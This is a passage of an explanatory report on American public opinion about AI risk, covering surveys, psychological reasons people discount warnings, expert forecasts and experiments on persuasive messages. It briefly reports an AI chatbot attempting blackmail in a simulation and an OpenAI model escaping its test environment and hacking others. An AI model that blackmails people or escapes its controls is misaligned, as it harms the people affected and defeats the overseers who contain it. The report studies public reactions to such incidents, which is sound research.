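Roser compared five recent US surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, but by very different margins. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac University Poll asked in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, without offering a middle answer, and 53% said harm and 34% said good. The negative shares are almost identical, but the positive share is nearly four times as high in the second poll. Some people with mildly favourable views may choose a middle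 answer when one is offered, but the questions also differ, since Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac asked for a prediction.

Roser included only surveys of randomly selected people, because panels that anyone can join sometimes produce absurd results. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew Research Center asked a random sample, only 3% did. People who click through a survey carelessly can make a rare opinion look common. YouGov uses a panel that people choose to join, so its figures deserve more caution than Pew's. Surprisingly high figures for extreme beliefs, such as expecting human extinction, also deserve more caution.

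Even a good sample can't remove the uncertainty if people have not made up their minds. The Annenberg researchers questioned most of the same adults twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two sets of answers about AI's expected effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Many people had changed their answers, although the national average had hardly changed. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor-in-chief, said that public opinion on AI was forming "in real time". She added that support for a universal basic income, one response to mass unemployment, depends on whether people imagine receiving $15,000 or $50,000. Support for a pause probably also depends on whether people imagine it lasting two weeks or 20 years.

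### What officials already treat as a security matter

Officials, as well as the general public, can accept something as a security threat. By the end of 2026, some officials were treating particular AI capabilities as security threats, even though most voters were not giving AI priority.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In December 2026, its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* described how two OpenAI models broke into its most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened,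 and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in.

A few days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public, did not name the algorithms and kept their methods secret. The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the US National Security Agency had already urged that the most sensitive networks move faster to newer encryption standards, and that Britain's cyber agency confirmed the discovery.

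Secrecy is one of the exceptional measures that Buzan and his co-authors list. Mathematicians normally publish their results so that others can check them, but the companies decided that publishing these would be too dangerous. They did not need to persuade voters first. But they said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, so the secrecy was an exceptional response to a specific technical danger, not to a threat to human survival.

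Both cases mostly concern misuse, because a hostile government or a criminal could use the same abilities to break into networks or read secret messages. Misuse is also the danger that more Americans chose in Quinnipiac's poll. The public and the officials may therefore fear the same kind of danger but differ in how precisely they can describe it, since a voter who worries that people will use AI to do harm may never have heard of a simulated company network.

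Americans disagree more about China. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump resisted calls to slow AI development because China might gain an advantage, which is also a security argument, but for going faster. In an AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of US adults said competing with China should be a highly important goal of AI policy, while eight in ten said the same of human control. In the same poll, 64% of adults and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% of adults thought it was developing too slowly.

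## Why people who have heard the warnings discount them

Some people understand the warnings about advanced AI and still don't find them alarming. The claim that people are unworried because they think AI is only search engines, phones and game-playing systems implies that they lack information. Psychologists, critics of the AI companies and some AI researchers give other reasons for discounting the warnings, and most of these don't depend on a person's experience with such products.

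### Normalcy bias

Barrat attributed inaction on AI partly to normalcy bias, which comes from assuming that life will go on as usual. The bias would lead people to respond weakly to warnings about anything they have never lived through, however good the evidence. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so the bias should be strong here.

Disaster researchers disagree about how much normalcy bias explains. Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, accepts that the concept has helped to identify over-optimistic decisions after disaster alerts, but argues that the bias is not strong when people face an alert and instead takes shape afterwards, as they try to make sense of what happened. For example, if a family hears a flood alert and waits ten minutes to see what the neighbours do, people will say the family was in denial only if the flood comes.

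Mileti and Peek (2000) reviewed research on how the public responds to warnings of nuclear power plant emergencies. They found significant evidence that people act to protect themselves, depending on the content of the warning and how it reaches them. A reactor warning can identify the towns in danger and the road residents should take. Warnings about superintelligence rarely include a place, a date or anything an ordinary person can do, which may be enough to explain a weak response.

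Calling people's calm normalcy bias also assumes that the danger is real. If an AI catastrophe never happens, their calm will look like good judgement. None of the public surveys described so far measured this bias.

### Availability and psychological distance

Muehlhauser based his argument about fiction on the availability heuristic, which is easier to test. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who described it in 1973, asked people whether letters such as K appear more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most chose the first, because words beginning with K come to mind more easily, but K is more common as the third letter. If people judge AI the same way, a danger without real examples should seem unlikely to them, and they should take it more seriously once they have seen for themselves what AI can do.

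Psychological distance is the sense that an event is far off, improbable or going to happen to somebody else. If it affects how much people worry, they should worry most about harms that are already happening or could affect them personally. Survey experiments by the University of Zurich found a similar pattern, with people much more worried about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about possible future catastrophes. This need not be an error, since a harm that is already happening is more certain than one that may never happen.

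*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists three reasons warnings of extinction are particularly hard to absorb. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they find nothing in their own lives to connect the warning to, and they underestimate exponential growth. For example, something that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as large after ten years. Someone who sees it grow from one to two in the first year, and expects it to keep adding one each year, will predict it to be only 11 times as large.

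People worry more about AI's effects on society than on themselves, as we would expect if they think of AI as a problem for others. The website Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 people recruited online. According to Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while participants were almost evenly split on whether they were concerned for themselves. Only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society.

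People tend to think that bad news applies less to them than to others. In 1980, Neil Weinstein reported that college students, on average, rated their own chances of misfortune as lower than their classmates'. In 1983, W. Phillips Davison described the "third-person effect", in which people think that harmful messages influence others more than themselves.

Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, tested what explains this gap for AI and work. He used responses from about 5,100 employed Americans in Pew Research Center's December 2022 survey, leaving out those who were unsure. Of these workers, 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only 40% expected one on themselves.

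Ford pointed out that three explanations of this gap make different predictions about people who use AI often:

- If the danger to oneself is merely hard to picture, as the availability heuristic suggests, then frequent users should be more likely to apply their worries about workers in general to themselves.
- If people reason their way to comforting conclusions, frequent users should be less likely to do so, because they have seen the technology's limits and can tell themselves that it could never do their job.
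- If people have a fixed tendency to see themselves as safer than others, use should make no difference.

The results favoured availability. Among light users, those who expected a major impact on workers generally were about 40 percentage points more likely than the rest to expect one on themselves. Among heavy users, the difference was about 50 points. If everyone expected the same impact on themselves as on workers generally, the difference would be 100 points.

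This is decent evidence that familiarity can make AI feel more relevant to people's own lives, but not quite evidence about fear. Ford calls the answers "concern", but a worker who expects a major impact may welcome it. ChatGPT was only a few weeks old then, so most of this use must have involved other kinds of AI. Frequent users may also have differed from everyone else in ways that Ford's adjustments for age, income, industry and other factors did not capture.

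Ford also warns that the gap between 71% and 40% may not be a bias. A plumber may be right to think that AI threatens accountants more than plumbers. This reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the plumbers too. A person who believes such a catastrophe is coming but feels personally safe is making a mistake. The surveys of jobs and society don't show how many people make this mistake.

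### Films

Barrat thought that films had dulled real concern about AI because the humans in them always win. If so, people who get their ideas about AI from films should be less likely to believe that it could take over. The best evidence is a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 Americans, reported in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022). In that survey, though, people who said they got information about AI from entertainment were about as likely as anyone else to think that AI could take over the world.

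Whether people found AI on screen realistic mattered more. The published counts allow a comparison between the 455 people who thought entertainment media depicted AI realistically and the 175 who thought it did not:

| Belief about AI | Thought AI on screen was realistic | Thought it was unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
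| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI (among those who were either optimistic or pessimistic) | 83% | 64% |

People who found AI on screen realistic were somewhat more likely to imagine apocalyptic robots (24% versus 19%). This seems to count against Barrat, but the difference is small enough to be chance in groups of this size. Nader and colleagues report a statistically significant relationship, possibly because their test also included the many people who had no opinion about realism. The people who found AI on screen realistic were also much more optimistic about AI, so believing what they saw did not make them pessimistic overall. Entertainment had given them plenty of positive examples too. When asked which images of AI from entertainment came to mind, more respondents chose helpful robots (647) than killer robots (527).

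Even a strong correlation would not show how films affect people's beliefs. Watching them might make a takeover seem possible, but people who already think a takeover is possible might find the films realistic for that reason. Or some people may be more willing than others to believe in dramatic technology, whether they see it in a film or read about it in a survey.

The correlation is also compatible with Barrat's theory. A viewer whom films had inoculated in Barrat's sense would treat killer robots as fiction, call the films unrealistic and say that AI could not take over the world. Her answers would strengthen the correlation that seems to refute him. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a study of stories about AI, likewise says that extreme visions of the future attract attention but are associated with fantasy. To find out whether happy endings matter, researchers would have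 to randomly assign people to watch a film in which the humans win or one in which they lose, then give both groups the same serious warning.

One case suggests that fiction can sharpen concern. The robot dogs that the New York police acquired from Boston Dynamics in 2020 reminded many residents of "Metalhead", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people. City council members mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the robots, and the police cancelled the contract in April 2021. People surely had other objections too, but the episode helped them explain what bothered them. It may have helped that *Black Mirror* seemed plausible. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, 57% called its portrayal of AI realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films.

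Before the survey, Nader and colleagues also showed clips from *Terminator 2* to small groups of students and staff at their university. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic, and that person expected it to look nothing like the films. They thought an AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. This is fairly close to the argument about loss of control that Barrat wanted people to understand.

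### Distrust of AI companies

People may also discount a warning because of who is giving it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they trusted the leaders of AI companies not so much (29%) or not at all (45%), and only 3% said they trusted them a lot. Some of the most prominent warnings now come from these companies, which are competing to build the systems they warn about.

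When AI executives warn that their product may be powerful enough to end humanity, listeners can interpret the warning as marketing, because it also advertises the product's power. They can also interpret it as hypocrisy, because they would expect people who really believed it to stop. Executives can reply that others would build the technology anyway, perhaps less carefully. That position is coherent, but someone with a financial interest in continuing would say the same thing, and the public has no easy way to distinguish sincere belief from self-interest.

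Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, shows how familiar the warnings have become to people who follow AI policy. He counted at least one wave of safety concern a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. He thought industry leaders were again describing the danger in terms everyone had heard before, and that only the "utopian hype" about AI matched the panic about rogue machines. Although he knows the warnings well, Sinha thinks both the hype and the panic misdirect public concern.

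However, distrust does not necessarily make people calm. Since 73% of people in the same poll were concerned about human survival, at least 47% must have had that concern and also distrusted the companies' leaders. Distrust may be a reason for many of them to worry, because they don't want people they distrust in charge of a dangerous technology. The poll had no question about whether anyone had dismissed a particular warning because it came from a company.

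Distrust of AI companies also can't explain why people took little notice of the warnings a decade earlier, because neither Barrat nor Hawking had an AI product to sell.

### How soon experts expect advanced AI

Some people who know the subject well are not alarmed because they expect advanced AI to take decades. They can cite the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting events. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reports that its experts disagree widely about the speed of AI progress.

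In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that an AI system existed that could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

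A reader of those figures could reasonably decide that other problems are more urgent, though the full forecast is less reassuring than "2050" sounds. The experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039. Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a one in five chance by then, and a two in five chance by 2050. The definition is also very demanding. An AI system that could write computer viruses better than anyone but was a mediocre architect would not meet it, yet might still be dangerous.

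The panel seems to have been underestimating the pace of AI progress. It also forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. Experts and superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's long-term impact over the previous nine months, and the superforecasters, whose estimates had started lower, raised theirs by more.

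The best-known case for faster progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very quickly. That November, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped to write it, gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively for AI that could do virtually everything people can, all later than the dates they had given in April. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their forecasts earlier again. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, shortened its timelines slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, and sharply in November. Everyone on the team that wrote the November update thought AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development.

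Forecasters are sensible to change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but it is hard for outsiders to know what to do with dates that move by years within months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of such forecasts, adds that researchers are not necessarily good at forecasting, because predicting the course of a field takes different skills from working in it. Someone who has followed these forecasts closely could end up with almost any date between 2027 and 2060.

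Expecting a long wait does not seem to explain the public's calm. In the panel's survey, members of the public gave a median date of 2037 for AI that could reliably do eight-hour software tasks, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. They also expected AI to have less impact by 2040 than the experts did. Yet only 42% of them thought its effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

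### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason for calm that would hold even if AI progressed quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean trivial. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

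Their argument depends on the steps between a new ability in the laboratory and its effect on the world. Researchers first have to develop a capable model. Companies then have to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Each step has its own speed limit. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. AI that made the discovery instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight, and a system a thousand times more intelligent would save no more time unless the testing also changed. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point about clinical trials in a more recent essay with Rishi Bommasani.

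*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) disputes that people are adopting AI unusually fast. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. Among doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. But the guide also says that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing them automatically. This weakens the first example, because a software update removed an obstacle that had seemed to lie in people's habits.

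*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that they move too quickly from saying AI's effects will arrive gradually to saying AI is like past technologies. The effects may be gradual only at first. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen make a similar objection in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, co-written with Narayanan and Kapoor. They agree that today's AI is a normal technology. When it automates one task, people move on to another, and the work that remains limits the overall speed. But if AI could learn new tasks as well as the best humans, it could take over the remaining work too, and people would no longer limit the speed.

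Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such a system would not be normal if anyone deployed it within the next decade. They don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience of the real world. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI that improves itself would still need that experience.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Kokotajlo and his colleagues about safety. Limits on how fast AI is adopted are less reassuring here, because a criminal doesn't need approval to use a new cyberweapon the way a hospital does to use a new drug. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a person could believe one and reject the other. They argue that people can control AI systems without making sure that the systems share human values. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect such controls to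 fail once AI is far more capable than the people operating them.

Even so, the joint essay supports precautions that a government could adopt without deciding who is right about 2027. Both sides say that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also want independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

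By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were putting more stress on how much change AI could bring. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and announce an organisation that will study, among other things, whether AI can improve itself. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check, where progress has been rapid, and open-ended work. In their first tests, AI agents tried to do their own research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests with better models.

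Most of the Americans who told Gallup that AI was just another technological advance had probably never heard of Narayanan and Kapoor, and some may have been thinking of their phones. But a person can also reach that answer after reading the warnings carefully, and learning more about what AI can do may not change that person's mind. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough the next day should decide whether people agreed with them. They said they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself.

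## What experiments show about explaining AI risk

The fourth step of the claim is that telling people more about advanced AI would make them take it seriously. This does not always happen, since Narayanan and Kapoor know the subject thoroughly and remain calm, but campaigners mostly want to reach people who have not heard the arguments. Researchers have given people a talk, an article or a few headlines and measured their views soon afterwards. Warnings usually make people somewhat more worried, but none of the studies below followed participants long enough to show whether the worry lasts.

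### Two ways to test a message

The simplest test is to ask the same people a question before and after they hear a message. If 40 out of 100 are worried beforehand and 50 are worried afterwards, at least ten people changed their answers. But the message may not be the reason. Some people answer differently when asked twice, and others want to please the speaker. If weeks pass between the two questions, the news may have changed their minds.

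In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to groups at random. One group reads a warning, a control group reads nothing or something unrelated, and both answer the same questions. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the warning must be the cause. This design can't show how the warning would affect people in ordinary life, where most would scroll past it. It also measures only the average effect, so a warning that worried half its readers and reassured the other half might seem to have no effect.

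Researchers can combine the two designs by questioning everyone twice and giving the message to a random half.

### A public talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's opinions before and after the event.

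About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

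The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, but this is misleading because the ranges were so wide that the median could only stay the same or jump by 20 points.

People who knew least about the arguments changed their minds most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
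| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from only two people, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also suggests that experts are hard to persuade. In that survey, 111 AI experts each read one of four texts, chosen at random, such as a warning by Stuart Russell or, for comparison, a Wired article that did not mention extinction. The responses showed only a slight trend towards concern, too weak to establish that the warnings had any effect.

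The Harvard event had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the six-point rise came from the arguments. Anonymous polling will have reduced the pressure to agree with Soares but may not have removed it. Soares also co-authored the study, so he was measuring his own persuasiveness.

The audience was very unusual. Its members had chosen to attend an evening event about the end of humanity, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement. After the event, 96% of the audience agreed.

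Even the pattern in the table is less certain than it looks, because people rated their prior familiarity with the arguments only after the event. Someone who had just changed their mind might have decided they had known very little before. People who knew the arguments well arrived with about the same estimates as people who hardly knew them. If hearing the arguments raised concern permanently, we would expect the well-informed to have arrived with higher estimates. Perhaps their worry had faded, or perhaps only unusually worried newcomers come to a talk with that title.

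### Reading about doomsday, chatbots or shopping

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment run between January and May 2026. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. The researchers recruited Americans without a background in computer science through Prolific and gave each of them one of five packets, with seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles.

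Two packets were about large language models, and two were about recommendation systems, which suggest things to watch on Netflix or buy on Amazon. For each technology, one packet used human-like language and the other avoided it. For example, one packet mentioned how language models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, "Doomsday", combined a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news report about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and an Anthropic study in which a chatbot attempted blackmail in a simulation. After excluding people who failed a reading test, Hou and colleagues had 815 participants, including 97 who had read the Doomsday packet.

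Human-like language made no detectable difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

The Doomsday packet lowered its readers' opinion of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, a tenth of the scale's range, and their faith in safety testing by 0.32 points. It did not change their overall view of whether AI would replace human workers.

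Oddly, Doomsday readers seemed slightly less worried about loss of control after reading about it. The reason is that the questions had changed. Beforehand, Hou and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with fairly mild statements, such as that humans may come to rely too heavily on AI. Afterwards the statements were stronger, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in all five groups, presumably because the later statements were harder to accept, so only the differences between groups tell us much. These figures combine the two packets on each technology:

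| Average change after reading | Recommendation systems | Large language models | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about loss of control | −0.72 | −0.35 | −0.14 |
| Faith in safety testing | +0.14 | +0.22 | −0.32 |
| Belief that AI is good for society | +0.08 | +0.13 | −0.40 |

Doomsday readers ended up more worried about loss of control than the other readers. Their before-and-after scores alone would have made the warning look like a failure. However, the difference between them and the people who read about language models is fairly small, and with only 97 Doomsday readers, some of it may be due to chance.

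The same row contains some of the best experimental evidence for the claim about products. People who had just read about recommendation systems were 0.37 points less worried about loss of control than people who had just read about language models. The groups had been equally worried beforehand and each had more than 300 members, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Having an everyday product in mind seems to make it harder, at least for a few minutes, to imagine AI escaping human control.

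Hou and colleagues designed the experiment to test something else, and many readers may have answered only about the systems they had just read about. People have no reason to fear losing the ability to turn off Netflix's suggestions. But judging all AI by such products is the mistake that Barrat and others thought the public was making. The effect was also narrow, because people who read about recommendation systems did not have a better opinion of AI's impact on society than people who read about language models.

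*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from the University of Delaware's March 2020 survey. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to see images of Siri and Alexa, personal robots, film villains such as the Terminator, or no images. The images by themselves had no clear effect on support for AI.

Adding a sentence of text had a small effect. On a scale from 0 to 4, support averaged 2.59 among people who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems and 2.41 among people who read that it could end humanity. The gap was widest when the picture matched the text. Support averaged 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with a picture of Siri and Alexa, and 2.22 among people who saw the frightening sentence with a picture of the film villains.

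### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think a warning can do harm even if people believe it. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords similarly argued that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

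The strongest version of this argument is about scarcity. A parliament can take up only a few AI bills, a newspaper can run only a few AI stories, and a regulator can hire only so many people. If they concentrate on a catastrophe that may never happen, they can do less for a woman whose loan application was rejected by a biased system, or a teenager whose classmates have made deepfake pornography of her. AI companies may benefit, because rules for hypothetical future systems cost them little today and the warnings may attract investors. This could happen even if the public cared as much as ever about present harms.

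*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the surge of investment in AI, since ChatGPT could explain both that surge and the surge of alarm about AI. The paper also points out that companies have shown strong concern about present harms, which can damage their brands.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments at the University of Zurich between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about catastrophic risks, present harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

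Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, whereas a fall would be expected if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran. They then repeated the question with 4,800 new participants and found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be due to chance.

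This is good evidence that people do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers of AI. It doesn't refute the argument about scarcity, however, because a parliament can't pass every bill even if people rate every danger highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to study what legislators, editors and funders do after a wave of warnings.

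### Arguments, messengers and stories

It is harder to establish which warnings work best. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes an informal poll in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each participant estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

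One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, yet it was the third worst at raising their estimates. How compelling people find a message may therefore be a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. But there were only about 45 people per argument, so much of the ranking could be noise.

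In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. The sample was tiny, but people who hear warnings in ordinary life often hear counterarguments too. At Harvard, Soares could answer Kestin's counterarguments immediately, which may be why they weakened his case less.

The argument that experts are worried did worst, although campaigners use it constantly. It may have backfired because the text mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while the median participant's initial estimate was 11%. One reader of the results suggested that the experts' figure had pulled people's estimates down.

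Other researchers have also found that the messenger matters less than one might expect. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave people positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The negative messages increased support for regulation, but it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. People might pay more attention to who is speaking when the subject is extinction, which is a stranger subject than energy use.

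Stories may help people think of dangers that would not otherwise occur to them. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared a control group with people who read stories about AI in healthcare and people who read and discussed them. It sorted the harms that people named into 17 types and measured their variety with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types. The control group scored 2.33, story readers 2.93 and those who also had a discussion 3.70, equivalent to naming about five, eight and 13 types equally often. People who name more types of harm are aware of more risks, but not necessarily more concerned about them.

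### Tests by campaigners and consultants

Campaigners have also tested messages, usually to find out what will get people to act. In October 2025, staff at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and two other organisations surveyed 1,063 Americans. As *From Catastrophic to Concrete* explains, they wrote 18 short messages on six themes. Fifteen times, each respondent saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

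But the survey measured only which messages people preferred, and the decoy about music is a reason to doubt that those are the messages that change minds. A message that comes last out of six may still work. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe raised concern, even though their participants worried more about present harms.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026, in which consultants tested a script in favour of AI safety rules. The first version cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, which may reflect general distrust of such executives. For the second round, the consultants replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test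 environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of it. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

The availability heuristic would predict this, since the incident gave people a real example to think of. But there was no control group, and the consultants had also changed other parts of the script. For instance, they now admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptical listeners more receptive.

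In the first round, Engagious also found that people supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If that is true of the wider public, campaigners may be able to win support for regulation without convincing anyone that AI could end humanity.

### How to measure a change

Suppose a charity wants to know whether a leaflet makes people more concerned about losing control of AI. It expects 50% of adults to be concerned without the leaflet and hopes for 55% with it. The charity should randomly choose who gets the leaflet, give everyone else one on an unrelated subject, and ask both groups the same question.

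It then has to decide how many people it needs. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance (called "power") of detecting the effect if it is real. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two expected shares:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

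With 0.50 and 0.55, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people in each group. To detect a rise to 60%, the charity would need only about 385 per group. With 97 people per group, the number who read the Doomsday packet, it could reliably detect only a rise of about 19 points or more.

Questioning everyone both before and after the experiment reduces the number of people needed, because it accounts for differences that already existed between them. If the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.64, as in the Annenberg surveys, about 920 people per group would be enough.

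The charity should also explain what it means by "AI", since people who read Hou and colleagues' packets answered differently depending on which systems they had just read about. FrameWorks Institute had found that the public did not have a good grasp of AI, so before its own experiments it ran a pilot survey asking 250 people how they define it (*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026).

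The best questions and timing depend on what the charity hopes to change. Measuring awareness on the same day is pointless, because everyone who has read the leaflet has heard of the danger. A month later, the charity could ask both groups to name any dangers of AI they have heard of, without offering a list, and then ask how concerned they are. If a third of people did not reply, it would need to start with about 2,340 per group to get 1,560 replies from each.

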